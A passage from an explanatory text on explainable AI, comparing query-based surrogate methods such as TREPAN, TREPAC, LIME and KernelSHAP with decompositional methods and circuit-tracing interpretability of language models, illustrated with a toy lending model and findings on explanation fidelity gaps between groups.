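TREPAN's trees are small partly because the experimenters capped them at 15 questions and because one question can list several conditions. Counting every condition, TREPAN's tree for protein coding was still smaller than C4.5's (36 conditions against 155), but its trees for the other three tasks were slightly or considerably larger.

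TREPAN also draws each value of an invented record separately, so it could combine an age of 20 with 30 years in the same job. Part of its limited tree could then describe how the network treats people who cannot exist.

### TREPAC: a bound on the tree's error

A fidelity of 94 percent on a few hundred test records does not guarantee the same fidelity on new ones. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with TREPAC, an algorithm similar to TREPAN. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard guarantee in machine learning theory. The surrogate should disagree with the model on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and the probability of drawing a sample for which this fails should be at most δ.

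TREPAC draws m random inputs, queries the model on each and grows a tree from the answers. Ozaki and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the finished tree disagrees with the model on at most k of the m inputs, and if m is at least k/ε and also satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(|H| × (k + 1) × ε¹⁻ᵏ ÷ δ) + k] + k.

Here |H| is the number of trees the algorithm could have produced. More possible trees require more queries, because one of them is more likely to fit the sample by luck. Tolerating more disagreements also requires more queries.

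In the lender example, three yes-or-no inputs give eight possible applicants, each of whom can be approved or refused, so there are 256 possible rules. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and k = 0, the formula gives a bound of 5 × ln 512, or about 31.2, so it requires 32 random queries. The outsider with the full table needed only eight queries and had no uncertainty left. The bound becomes useful when the table is enormous and there are few candidate trees, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of trees.

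The guarantee requires two conditions that are hard to meet in practice. First, one of the candidate trees must match the model exactly. The lender's model meets this condition if the candidates include trees with five single-input questions, but nobody can normally know whether a large neural network meets it. Second, the sample must come from the same distribution of inputs as the cases of interest. If an outsider queries the model with randomly invented applicants, the guarantee covers invented applicants and may not hold for the lender's real ones.

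TREPAC also lacks one of TREPAN's strengths, the ability to create new records wherever the tree needs them, because it draws its whole sample at the start. Ozaki and colleagues would like to add this targeted sampling, but it changes the distribution that the proof depends on.

They tested TREPAC on four language models of the BERT and RoBERTa families, which are trained to fill in a missing word. Every test sentence followed one template, which gave a person's period of birth, birthplace and occupation but left out the pronoun. They recorded whether the model favoured "he" or "she" for the gap. Five periods, nine places and eight occupations gave 22 yes-or-no inputs. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the required samples ranged from 124 sentences, for a tree with three questions and no disagreements, to 546, for a tree with 18 questions and up to 15 disagreements.

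The trees disagreed with the models on less than 20 percent of the sampled sentences, and agreed on all of them only at 18 questions. Occupation mattered most for the choice of pronoun. The most frequent rule linked nurses to "she", and others linked industrialists, footballers and boxers to "he".

These findings agree with earlier research on the same models, but the experiment is a weak test of the bound. The template allows only 5 × 9 × 8 = 360 different sentences, and six of the 16 sample sizes are larger than that, so the experimenters could have queried every sentence and calculated the fidelity exactly. An error allowance of 20 percent is also large for anyone who wants to rely on the tree in a particular case.

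### LIME: a surrogate around one record

A tree for the whole model may be wrong about Ana even if its average fidelity is high. The same approach becomes subject-centric when the queries concentrate on records like hers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). For a record x, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

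L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

The terms have the following meanings:

- f is the model, and its output can be a probability or a yes-or-no decision.
- g comes from a family of simple models, usually weighted sums of the inputs.
- z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is the same copy in a form that people can read, such as a list of which words are present in a text.
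- πₓ(z) is the weight of the copy, which falls as its distance from x grows. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
- L is therefore the total squared error of the surrogate, with errors near x counting most.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the main version it is zero if g uses at most K inputs and infinite if it uses more.

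LIME makes the altered copies at random, queries the model on each, selects K inputs and fits their weights. Using 5,000 copies, LIME explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by a large image classifier took about ten minutes.

Ana's case is small enough to use all eight possible records instead of a random sample. Give her own record a weight of 1, records that differ in one input 1/4, those that differ in two 1/16 and the one that differs in all three 1/64. The best-fitting weighted sum is then

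g = −0.23 + 0.32 × (steady income) + 0.68 × (no past default) + 0.68 × (long residence).

For Ana this gives 0.09, below a cut-off of 0.5, so the surrogate also refuses her. The weights indicate that a clean record or a long residence would count about twice as much as income for people like her. At this cut-off, the surrogate gives the same decision as the model for all eight applicants.

The result depends on choices Ana would not see. If every record counts equally, all three inputs get a weight of 0.5. As the neighbourhood shrinks towards Ana's record, the weight of income approaches 0 and the other two weights approach 1, because changing her income alone would not alter the decision but changing either of the other inputs would. All these weights are correct solutions to LIME's formula, and they differ only in how much of the model they describe.

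The limit on complexity can also reduce fidelity. With K = 2, LIME drops income, which has the smallest weight. The shorter surrogate wrongly approves an applicant who has only a clean record and another who has only a long residence, so its fidelity across the eight possible applicants falls to 75 percent. Ana's explanation would not mention income, even though she would need to keep hers for either change to help.

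Explanations of single cases can still reveal a fault in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish online discussion group messages about Christianity from those about atheism. It was 94 percent accurate on messages outside its training data. LIME showed that a prediction relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data that would be useless elsewhere, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

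### KernelSHAP: shares of one decision

LIME's weights describe how the surrogate responds to changes. A feature attribution answers another question: how much did each input contribute to this particular output? One way to calculate it comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members according to what each adds. Here the inputs are the members, and the amount to divide is the difference between Ana's result and a baseline result. With M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

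φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The quantity v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have Ana's values and the rest have baseline values. The factor in the first bracket makes the result an average over all orders of switching the inputs from baseline to Ana's values.

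Take as the baseline all eight possible applicants, counted equally, and write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The averages are:

| Inputs set to Ana's values | Average decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Steady income | 0.75 |
| Past default | 0.25 |
| Short residence | 0.25 |
| Steady income, past default | 0.50 |
| Steady income, short residence | 0.50 |
| Past default, short residence | 0 |
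| All three | 0 |

Adding Ana's steady income to the empty set raises the average by 0.25, and this step has a factor of 1/3. Adding it after the default alone or the residence alone also raises the average by 0.25, with a factor of 1/6 each time. Adding it after both does not change the average. Her income therefore scores 0.25 × (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 1/6, or about +0.17. The same calculation gives −0.33 for her default and −0.33 for her short residence. The three scores add up to −0.50, the difference between her refusal (0) and the average decision (0.50).

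Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores add up to the model's output, as Ana's do. An input that is missing from the record scores zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its score does not fall. LIME's usual settings do not satisfy all three properties.

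Their method KernelSHAP estimates the values from queries by fitting a weighted sum, much as LIME does. It looks for the scores that minimise

Σ w(S) × (v(S) − φ₀ − the sum of φᵢ for the inputs in S)²,

where φ₀ is the baseline output, and w(S) equals M − 1 divided by the product of three numbers: the number of sets of the same size as S, the size of S, and the number of inputs outside S. For Ana, each of the six sets with one or two inputs gets a weight of 1/3. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the scores to account for the whole difference between the baseline and her result. Fitting the eight averages in the table gives +0.17, −0.33 and −0.33 again. With many inputs there are too many sets to try, so KernelSHAP fits a sample of them and the scores become estimates.

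The baseline matters as much for Shapley values as the width of the neighbourhood does for LIME, so a set of Shapley values is incomplete without it. If the lender compares Ana with an ideal applicant who has all three advantages, her income scores 0 and the other two inputs score −0.50 each. If it compares her with someone who has none, every score is 0, because both applicants are refused and there is no difference to divide among the inputs.

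Another difficulty is that inputs in real data are often related. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that KernelSHAP by default fills in missing inputs from a fixed reference, which assumes that the inputs are independent. Some of the combinations KernelSHAP tries may therefore never occur in practice, like TREPAN's invented applicants.

### Unusual applicants and fidelity gaps

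LIME can fail unusual applicants, who Edwards and Veale feared may be the most likely to ask for an explanation. Tomas, who is in the middle of the second lender's pocket of refusals, is an example. If LIME samples evenly around him, the approvals above his income cancel out those below it, and the same happens with his years at his address, so both inputs get a weight of zero. If the neighbourhood is wide enough to contain mostly approved people, the surrogate wrongly predicts that he was approved.

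KernelSHAP's scores must add up to the model's output, so they always match the model's decision about Tomas. When KernelSHAP compares him with an approved applicant who has a higher income and a longer residence, it gives each input a score of −0.50. Tomas would naturally conclude that he earns too little, although a lower income would also have got him the loan.

Researchers have since measured whether explanations are worse for some groups of people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, used data on income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. On each dataset they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, a simpler model based on a weighted sum. They explained both with LIME, SHAP and two surrogates for the whole model: a small decision tree and a generalised additive model,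 which adds up a separate curve for each input. They compared the explanations' fidelity between the sexes or racial groups.

The largest gaps were in the explanations of the neural network for bar exams. LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average for all students. The gap was 13.5 points for the additive model and 11.5 for the tree. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. Gaps on the intensive care and reoffending data were at most 2.4 points. LIME's gaps were also small for logistic regression, possibly because a weighted sum can imitate such a model well across all inputs.

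SHAP had no gap when it used all the inputs, because its scores then add up to the model's output for everyone by construction, as they did for Tomas. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep explanations short, it had gaps too.

Refitting LIME's surrogates with extra weight on the cases they had got wrong narrowed the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets when the model was a neural network. Training the tree on equal numbers from each group did not narrow them consistently. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, which suggests that a shortage of data is not the only cause.

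Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, examined possible causes by simulating 20,000 people in two groups and changing one feature of the data at a time. They trained models on the simulated people and explained them with LIME. These were the largest gaps in fidelity between the two groups:

| What the experimenters varied | Largest gap, in percentage points |
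|---|---|
| One group's share of the training data, from 5 to 50 percent | 1.6 |
| Leaving out an input that affects the outcome | 1.6 |
| Training data that omit part of one group's range | 4.5 |
| A different relationship between inputs and outcome in each group | 27.6 |

The last row would describe a lender whose customers in two regions default for different reasons. When group membership affected the outcome, gaps were smaller if the model could use it. Real data gave a similar but weaker result. With equal numbers of men and women in the income data, Mhasawade and colleagues still found gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points.

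*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a study of healthcare predictions in which LIME and SHAP explanations had lower fidelity and were less stable for minority patients, which the researchers attributed to the small number of such patients in the training data. The simulation casts some doubt on this as a general cause, because changing only the group's size had little effect. In real data, however, a small group may also differ from the majority in other ways, which makes it hard to tell whether its size or those differences are responsible.

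This evidence supports Edwards and Veale only in part. It shows that explanations can be good on average but poor for particular people, but the comparisons are by sex and race. Tomas could belong to the majority group in every comparison and still be badly served. None of these studies tested the claim directly, which would mean sorting people by how unusual their records are and finding out which of them ask for explanations. A provider can still check each explanation separately. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the provider can estimate LIME's fit on the same altered copies it was trained on and show the user the result. A poor fit would at least warn Tomas that the explanation is unreliable.

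### Explaining language models

In principle, pedagogical methods work on a language model of any size, but a surrogate for an entire language model could be infeasible to compute. Ozaki and colleagues therefore described one narrow behaviour, the choice of a pronoun in a fixed sentence. LIME and SHAP are even narrower, explaining one output at a time. They treat the words of a text as inputs, remove or mask some of them and record how the output changes.

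In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for sentences about men and women. They explained the outputs of five language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large, using LIME, SHAP and four methods that require access to the model's internals. Many of the test sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". In other tests, the models had to recognise stereotypes or predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants.

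The experimenters scored each explanation on seven measures. One measures how far the model's confidence falls when the words that the explanation ranks as most important are removed. If confidence hardly falls, the explanation has missed what the model relied on. Others measure how many words the explanation involves and how much it changes when the input changes slightly.

Of 5,040 combinations of model, dataset, method, measure and training run, 72.4 percent showed a statistically significant difference in explanation quality between the genders. In 54.8 percent the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally a small effect. The difference was that large in 57 percent of the combinations using LIME and 59 percent of those using SHAP. Which gender had the better explanations varied with the model and the measure.

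Biased training data do not fully account for the result. When Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on only the matched sentences, more than 80 percent of the runs still showed a significant difference. The models were about equally accurate for both genders, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

The largest model in the study, RoBERTa-large, has about 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading language models of 2026. Gender differences were often rarer in RoBERTa-large than in the smaller models, so they might be rarer still in larger ones. But on the matched sentences, LIME and SHAP explanations of RoBERTa-large nearly always differed in complexity between the genders, while explanations from most of the methods that use the model's internals seldom did.

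## Decompositional explanations built from a model's internal parts

Suppose the lender built its model as a single unit of a neural network. Each of the three inputs has a weight of 4, and the unit's threshold is 6. One "yes" gives a sum of 4, which is below the threshold, and two give 8, which is above it. Anyone who can see the weights and the threshold can work out the rule "at least two of three" without submitting any records to the model. Early decompositional methods automated this arithmetic and applied it to every unit in a network.

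### Searching for sets of weights

Units in the networks of the early 1990s varied their output gradually instead of switching sharply between off and on. A unit subtracted its threshold from the weighted sum and passed the difference, z, through the logistic function 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose value lies between 0 and 1. The lender's unit would output 0.12 for Ana, 0.88 for an applicant with two advantages and more than 0.99 for one with all three.

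Subset search treats every unit as fully on or fully off. Each link therefore carries either its whole weight or nothing, so explaining a unit means finding the sets of links whose weights add up to more than the threshold. The search tries single links first, then pairs, then larger sets, and drops any set that contains a smaller successful one. For the lender's unit, no single link's weight reaches 6, but the total for each of the three pairs does, so the search produces three rules, one for each pair of advantages.

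Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, considered subset search the state of the art in published work but found two faults in it. The number of sets doubles with every link, so practical versions limit the search, for example by capping the number of conditions in a rule. The rules also obscure simple patterns. Suppose the lender adds an input for a recently missed payment, with a weight of −4. Subset search now returns four rules. Three of them each require a different pair of advantages and no missed payment, and the fourth requires all three advantages. A reader would have to notice that together these mean "at least three of these four: steady income, no past default, long residence, no missed payment".

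### MofN: grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik's own algorithm, MofN, looks for rules of this form directly. It treats links with similar weights as interchangeable, so it can count them instead of trying every combination:

1. At each unit, group the links with similar weights.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the unit is on, or that never does so in a way that matters for the training examples.
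4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
5. Write one rule for each unit from the remaining weights and the threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify the rule to "at least m of these n".

Suppose training gave the lender's unit weights of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 for the three familiar inputs and 0.3 for each of four others. MofN replaces the first three weights with their average, 4.0. An applicant with one advantage then scores 4.0, and the four small weights can add only 1.2, which is not enough to reach the threshold of 6. An applicant with two advantages scores 8.0 and passes without the small weights. MofN therefore removes them, leaving the rule "at least two of three". A full subset search would have had 128 possible sets of the seven links to consider.

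MofN also treats units as fully on or off. To make this assumption more accurate, Towell and Shavlik steepen the logistic curve while retraining the thresholds. Al Iqbal trains the whole network with a curve at least 100 times steeper than usual. These changes make the rules more exact, but the rules then describe a network altered to be easier to explain.

The algorithm also assumes that training does not change what a unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from hand-written rules, so each hidden unit began with a name, such as "contact" for the place where a protein binds to DNA. The extracted rules keep these names. If a unit has come to respond to something else, its name will mislead the reader. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable in their networks, but units in a network trained from random weights start without names.

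They tested both methods on promoters and on splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts unneeded material out of a gene's sequence. On the training examples, MofN's rules agreed with the networks in 99 percent of cases for promoters and 93 percent for splice junctions. The rules from subset search agreed in 87 and 86 percent of cases, and there were more than 300 of them for each problem. When the networks were wrong, MofN's rules made the same mistake only 10 percent of the time on promoters and 31 percent on splice junctions, so someone using them to investigate a mistake would usually find that the rules gave a different answer.

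### NN2Rules: an exact list of rules

Most of these methods suited only small networks. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 14 algorithms and found that only one, DeepRED, was designed for networks with many hidden layers. By then most networks also used a different kind of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU version of the lender's unit would output 2 for an applicant with two advantages and 6 for one with all three. A rule that records only "on" would lose this difference, which a later unit could use.

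*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) solves this by listing, for each unit, conditions on the inputs and the formula for the unit's output under each condition. The lender's ReLU would have two cases: the output is 4 times the number of advantages minus 6 if there are at least two, and zero otherwise. At the next layer, the method combines the conditions, adds up the formulas and works out when the new sum is positive. The conditions that make the final unit's sum positive are the rules for "yes". If every input has a fixed set of categories, the finished list agrees with the network on every possible input.

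Lal and Mithal compared the list with a decision tree trained on the network's outputs. They called the tree TREPAN, but it used only the original training records and did not generate new ones as TREPAN does. They also tested a shorter list of only the rules that applied to at least one training record. The networks had two hidden layers, with six and three units.

| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Short list: fidelity | Tree: fidelity | Short list: fidelity on network's errors | Tree: fidelity on network's errors |
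|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 53.1% | 87.5% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% | 53.8% | 38.5% |

The full list had 100 percent fidelity on all four datasets, including on the network's errors. This is the main advantage of a complete decomposition, because a developer investigating a mistake needs an explanation that reproduces it. But the list for the income network, which had only nine inputs and nine hidden units, contained 12,802 rules, far more than the 1,793 entries needed to list every distinct high earner in the training data.

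The short lists were easier to read but lost part of this advantage. On nursery admissions, the short list reproduced barely half of the network's errors, far fewer than the tree did. The networks for nursery admissions and cars were wrong on fewer than 4 percent of test records, so the figures for their errors are probably based on few cases. Lal and Mithal do not give the size of the trees, so it is unclear whether the short lists were easier to read than the trees.

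### Tracing one output back to its inputs

El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 81 rule-extraction methods, 78 of which describe the whole network. Ana could instead get a subject-centric explanation from the same weights by tracing her own input values through the network.

The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. For the lender's logistic unit with output a, the gradient for each input is 4 × a × (1 − a). This is 0.42 for Ana and 0.01 for an applicant with all three advantages, so the explanation depends on the applicant even though the weights do not. It is still a poor explanation for Ana because it gives her steady income the same score as her past default, although she already has the income and a yes-or-no input cannot go any higher.

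Integrated gradients, a method introduced in 2017, instead compares her with a baseline record x′. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to her record x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the size of the change:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient of input i between x′ and x.

If the baseline is an applicant with all three advantages, Ana's income scores 0, and her default and short residence score −0.44 each. The scores add up to −0.88, the difference between her output of 0.12 and the baseline applicant's 0.998. With the same baseline, KernelSHAP's scores were 0, −0.50 and −0.50, because it divided the decision, which is 0 or 1, rather than the unit's raw output.

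Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. In its basic form, each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the weighted sum. For an applicant with a steady income and a clean record, these two inputs each contributed 4 to a total of 8, so each receives half the score. Ana's income was her only input that contributed to the sum, so it receives the whole score, although it counted in her favour. The reasons for her refusal are recorded as zeros, so they add nothing to the sum and receive none of the score.

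The lender could change this explanation without changing any decisions. If it recorded "past default" and "short residence" as 1 instead of 0, it would need weights of −4 for both and a constant of +2 to keep the same scores. Ana's contributions would then be +4 for income and −4 for each of the others, which is a sensible account of her refusal. Relevance scores therefore depend on how the owner codes the data, much as Shapley values depend on the baseline.

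Attribution methods also rarely establish how the important inputs relate to each other, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues note. Scores of −4 and −4 do not show that correcting either input would be enough for Ana, but the rule "at least two of three" does.

### Methods on the border

Some methods, such as reporting a regression's coefficients, are hard to classify because the same numbers can be obtained by inspecting the model or by querying it. An engineer at the lender can read the income weight of 4 from the code. An outsider who sees numerical scores can submit the record (0, 0, 0) and get −6, then submit (1, 0, 0) and get −2, and conclude that the weight of income is 4. Two more queries reveal the other weights. An outsider who sees only decisions cannot determine the exact coefficients, because weights of 1 with a threshold of 1.5 would produce the same approvals and refusals.

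There are two ways to score the importance of a random forest's inputs. One adds up how much the trees' questions about each input improved the separation of the classes during training, which requires access to the trees. The other shuffles an input's values among the records and measures how far the forest's accuracy falls. This requires only queries and some records with known answers, so it is pedagogical. Both are called "variable importance", so a lender that publishes such scores should state which method it used.

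Sources disagree most about how to classify gradient methods. Lal and Mithal list HypInv as pedagogical, although it follows the network's gradients from a training record to the decision boundary. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify two older measures of an input's influence differently. They class the causal index as eclectic because it multiplies the weights along each path through the network and adds up the products, and a sensitivity index as pedagogical because it measures how the output changes when the input is varied.

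Most of these cases can be classified by the access the method needs. An outsider who sees numerical scores can estimate a gradient by nudging each input slightly, which takes one query per input and one for the original record. This fails if the model returns only decisions, since a small nudge normally leaves the decision unchanged. HypInv is therefore pedagogical when it uses estimated gradients and eclectic when it uses gradients calculated from the weights. An owner could also supply the gradients through an online interface without revealing the weights, which would give outsiders more than query access but much less than access to the whole model.

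### Learned features in language models

Writing rules for every unit in a large language model is impractical, and the units are hard to interpret. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token with many units, usually called neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Towell and Shavlik could name their units in advance, but nobody can do this for the neurons in a large language model.

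Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse dictionary, to rewrite the neurons' activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A type called a transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. If xˡ is what the MLP at layer l receives and yˡ is what it outputs, the transcoder computes

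aˡ = σ(Wˡ xˡ) and ŷˡ = V¹ˡ a¹ + V²ˡ a² + … + Vˡˡ aˡ.

Here aˡ lists the activations of the features at layer l, σ sets most of them to zero, and ŷˡ is the transcoder's estimate of yˡ. Training adjusts the weights in W and V to reduce the squared difference between ŷ and y, with a penalty for using many features.

Swapping the MLPs for the transcoder gives a replacement model, a surrogate with the same layers as the original. The replacement model makes mistakes, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model and add an error node wherever the transcoder's estimate is off. The corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

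The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how one prompt led to one output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t),

and the connections into a feature add up to its total input. This is the same calculation as in the lender's unit, where each "yes" sends 1 × 4. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the weakest. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and four fifths of the explained behaviour. A researcher then groups related features by hand. An attribution graph is a subject-centric explanation, since another prompt would produce another graph.

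### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features. In one case they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The model might have identified the state first, or it might have repeated an association between the two cities from its training data.

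The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together promoted the answer "Austin". The shorter route consisted of direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They fixed the feature groups and their labels before measuring the effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

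They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, since a direct association between Dallas and Austin could not produce the capital of California. The experiment does not show how much the direct route contributed.

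In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B without training a dictionary. They scored individual neurons with a relevance method, which fixes the model's nonlinear parts at their values for one prompt and multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient. They used the scores to select 257 neurons for the Dallas question, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups that matched the ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states.

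Using neurons avoids error nodes, because neurons are the model's own parts. It also challenges the belief that neurons are too tangled to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further, describing many transcoder features in its subtitle as "neurons in disguise". But a circuit of neurons can be too large for a person to read. *ADAG* (2026) uses a program to group the neurons in a circuit and describe each group in words.

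### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues rightly presented the Dallas circuit as a success. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also do not explain why attention moved information from one token to another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

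A stricter test runs the replacement model without error nodes to correct its output. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model, and their largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts. Agreement on ordinary text could be higher, because they had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence.

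Two milder measures estimate how much of a graph passes through readable features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. If a graph has three steps and every node takes 90 percent of its input from features or tokens, completeness is 90 percent, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. For one example graph, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

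The part of a model that an explanation leaves uninterpreted can be essential to the model's calculation. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related method in which removing certain error nodes, which represent this uninterpreted part, severely disrupted the model. In such a case, the diagram is readable but doesn't explain something the calculation depends on.

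Results improved in 2026, but mostly on narrow tasks or by small amounts. Arora and colleagues achieved nearly complete coverage of one simple behaviour, making a verb agree with its subject. They kept a small set of neurons as they were, set the others to their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

share preserved = (preference with the circuit − preference with no neurons intact) ÷ (preference of the full model − preference with no neurons intact).

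About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. Arora and colleagues call this ratio faithfulness, though it measures whether the output is preserved, not whether the circuit computes it in the same way as the full model.

The Dallas result also held on a larger set of similar questions. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group and label the features in graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Of the 100 questions, half had an American state as the middle step and half had a country. The program found a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made the answer more likely. Annotating a graph this way cost about five cents, whereas a researcher can spend one or two hours on one.

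Open-ended searches produced less. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had a language model select ten for human review. Two of the ten were interesting. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found.

For ordinary text, a large part of the computation remains unexplained. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B. Earlier designs with a fixed limit allowed the same number of active features in every layer. Theirs shares one limit of 360 across the whole model, so harder layers can use more. It left 27.1 percent of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6 percent for equal limits and 32.2 percent for the kind of transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used. The middle layers were the hardest to explain.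 Equal limits left more than 40 percent unexplained in layers 15 to 19, and the shared limit reduced this by less than two percentage points.

For full replacement, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still gives a figure of about 50 percent. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model produced the same token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. The paper's prompts all concerned how AI agents store and use memories, so the two figures are not comparable.

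A decomposition can become outdated when the model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) altered a single fact in a language model and kept using the transcoder trained on the old version. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only 0.06. Scores on prompts about other facts hardly changed. Training the transcoder further on general text did not restore the replacement score. An owner that updates its model would therefore have to check the transcoder again, particularly on whatever the update was meant to change.

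## Whether outside queries can show how a model decides

Decompositional methods need more access and more work than pedagogical ones. The extra effort is worthwhile only if it establishes something that queries cannot. The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation should describe the process the model actually uses.
2. Queries reveal only which outputs go with which inputs.
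3. Different processes can give the same outputs for the same inputs.
4. Therefore, queries cannot settle which process a model uses.

The argument is about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation describes the process a model uses to reach its answers. If the argument is sound, even a pedagogical explanation with perfect fidelity, meaning that it always matches the model's answers, may be unfaithful.

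### Two lenders with the same decisions

Lender A, the original, has a single unit with three weights of 4 and a threshold of 6. Lender B uses the same inputs but has three detectors, one for each pair of inputs. A detector fires when its two inputs add up to more than 1.5, and Lender B approves if any detector fires.

| Record | A's weighted sum | A's decision | B's largest pair sum | B's decision |
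|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 4 | refuse | 1 | refuse |
| (1, 1, 0) | 8 | approve | 2 | approve |
| (1, 1, 1) | 12 | approve | 2 | approve |
| (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | 8.4 | approve | 1.4 | refuse |

The two models agree on all eight yes-or-no records. So with the same settings, Ana would get the same counterfactuals, LIME weights and Shapley values from either lender, even though A adds up an applicant's advantages and B checks for a strong pair.

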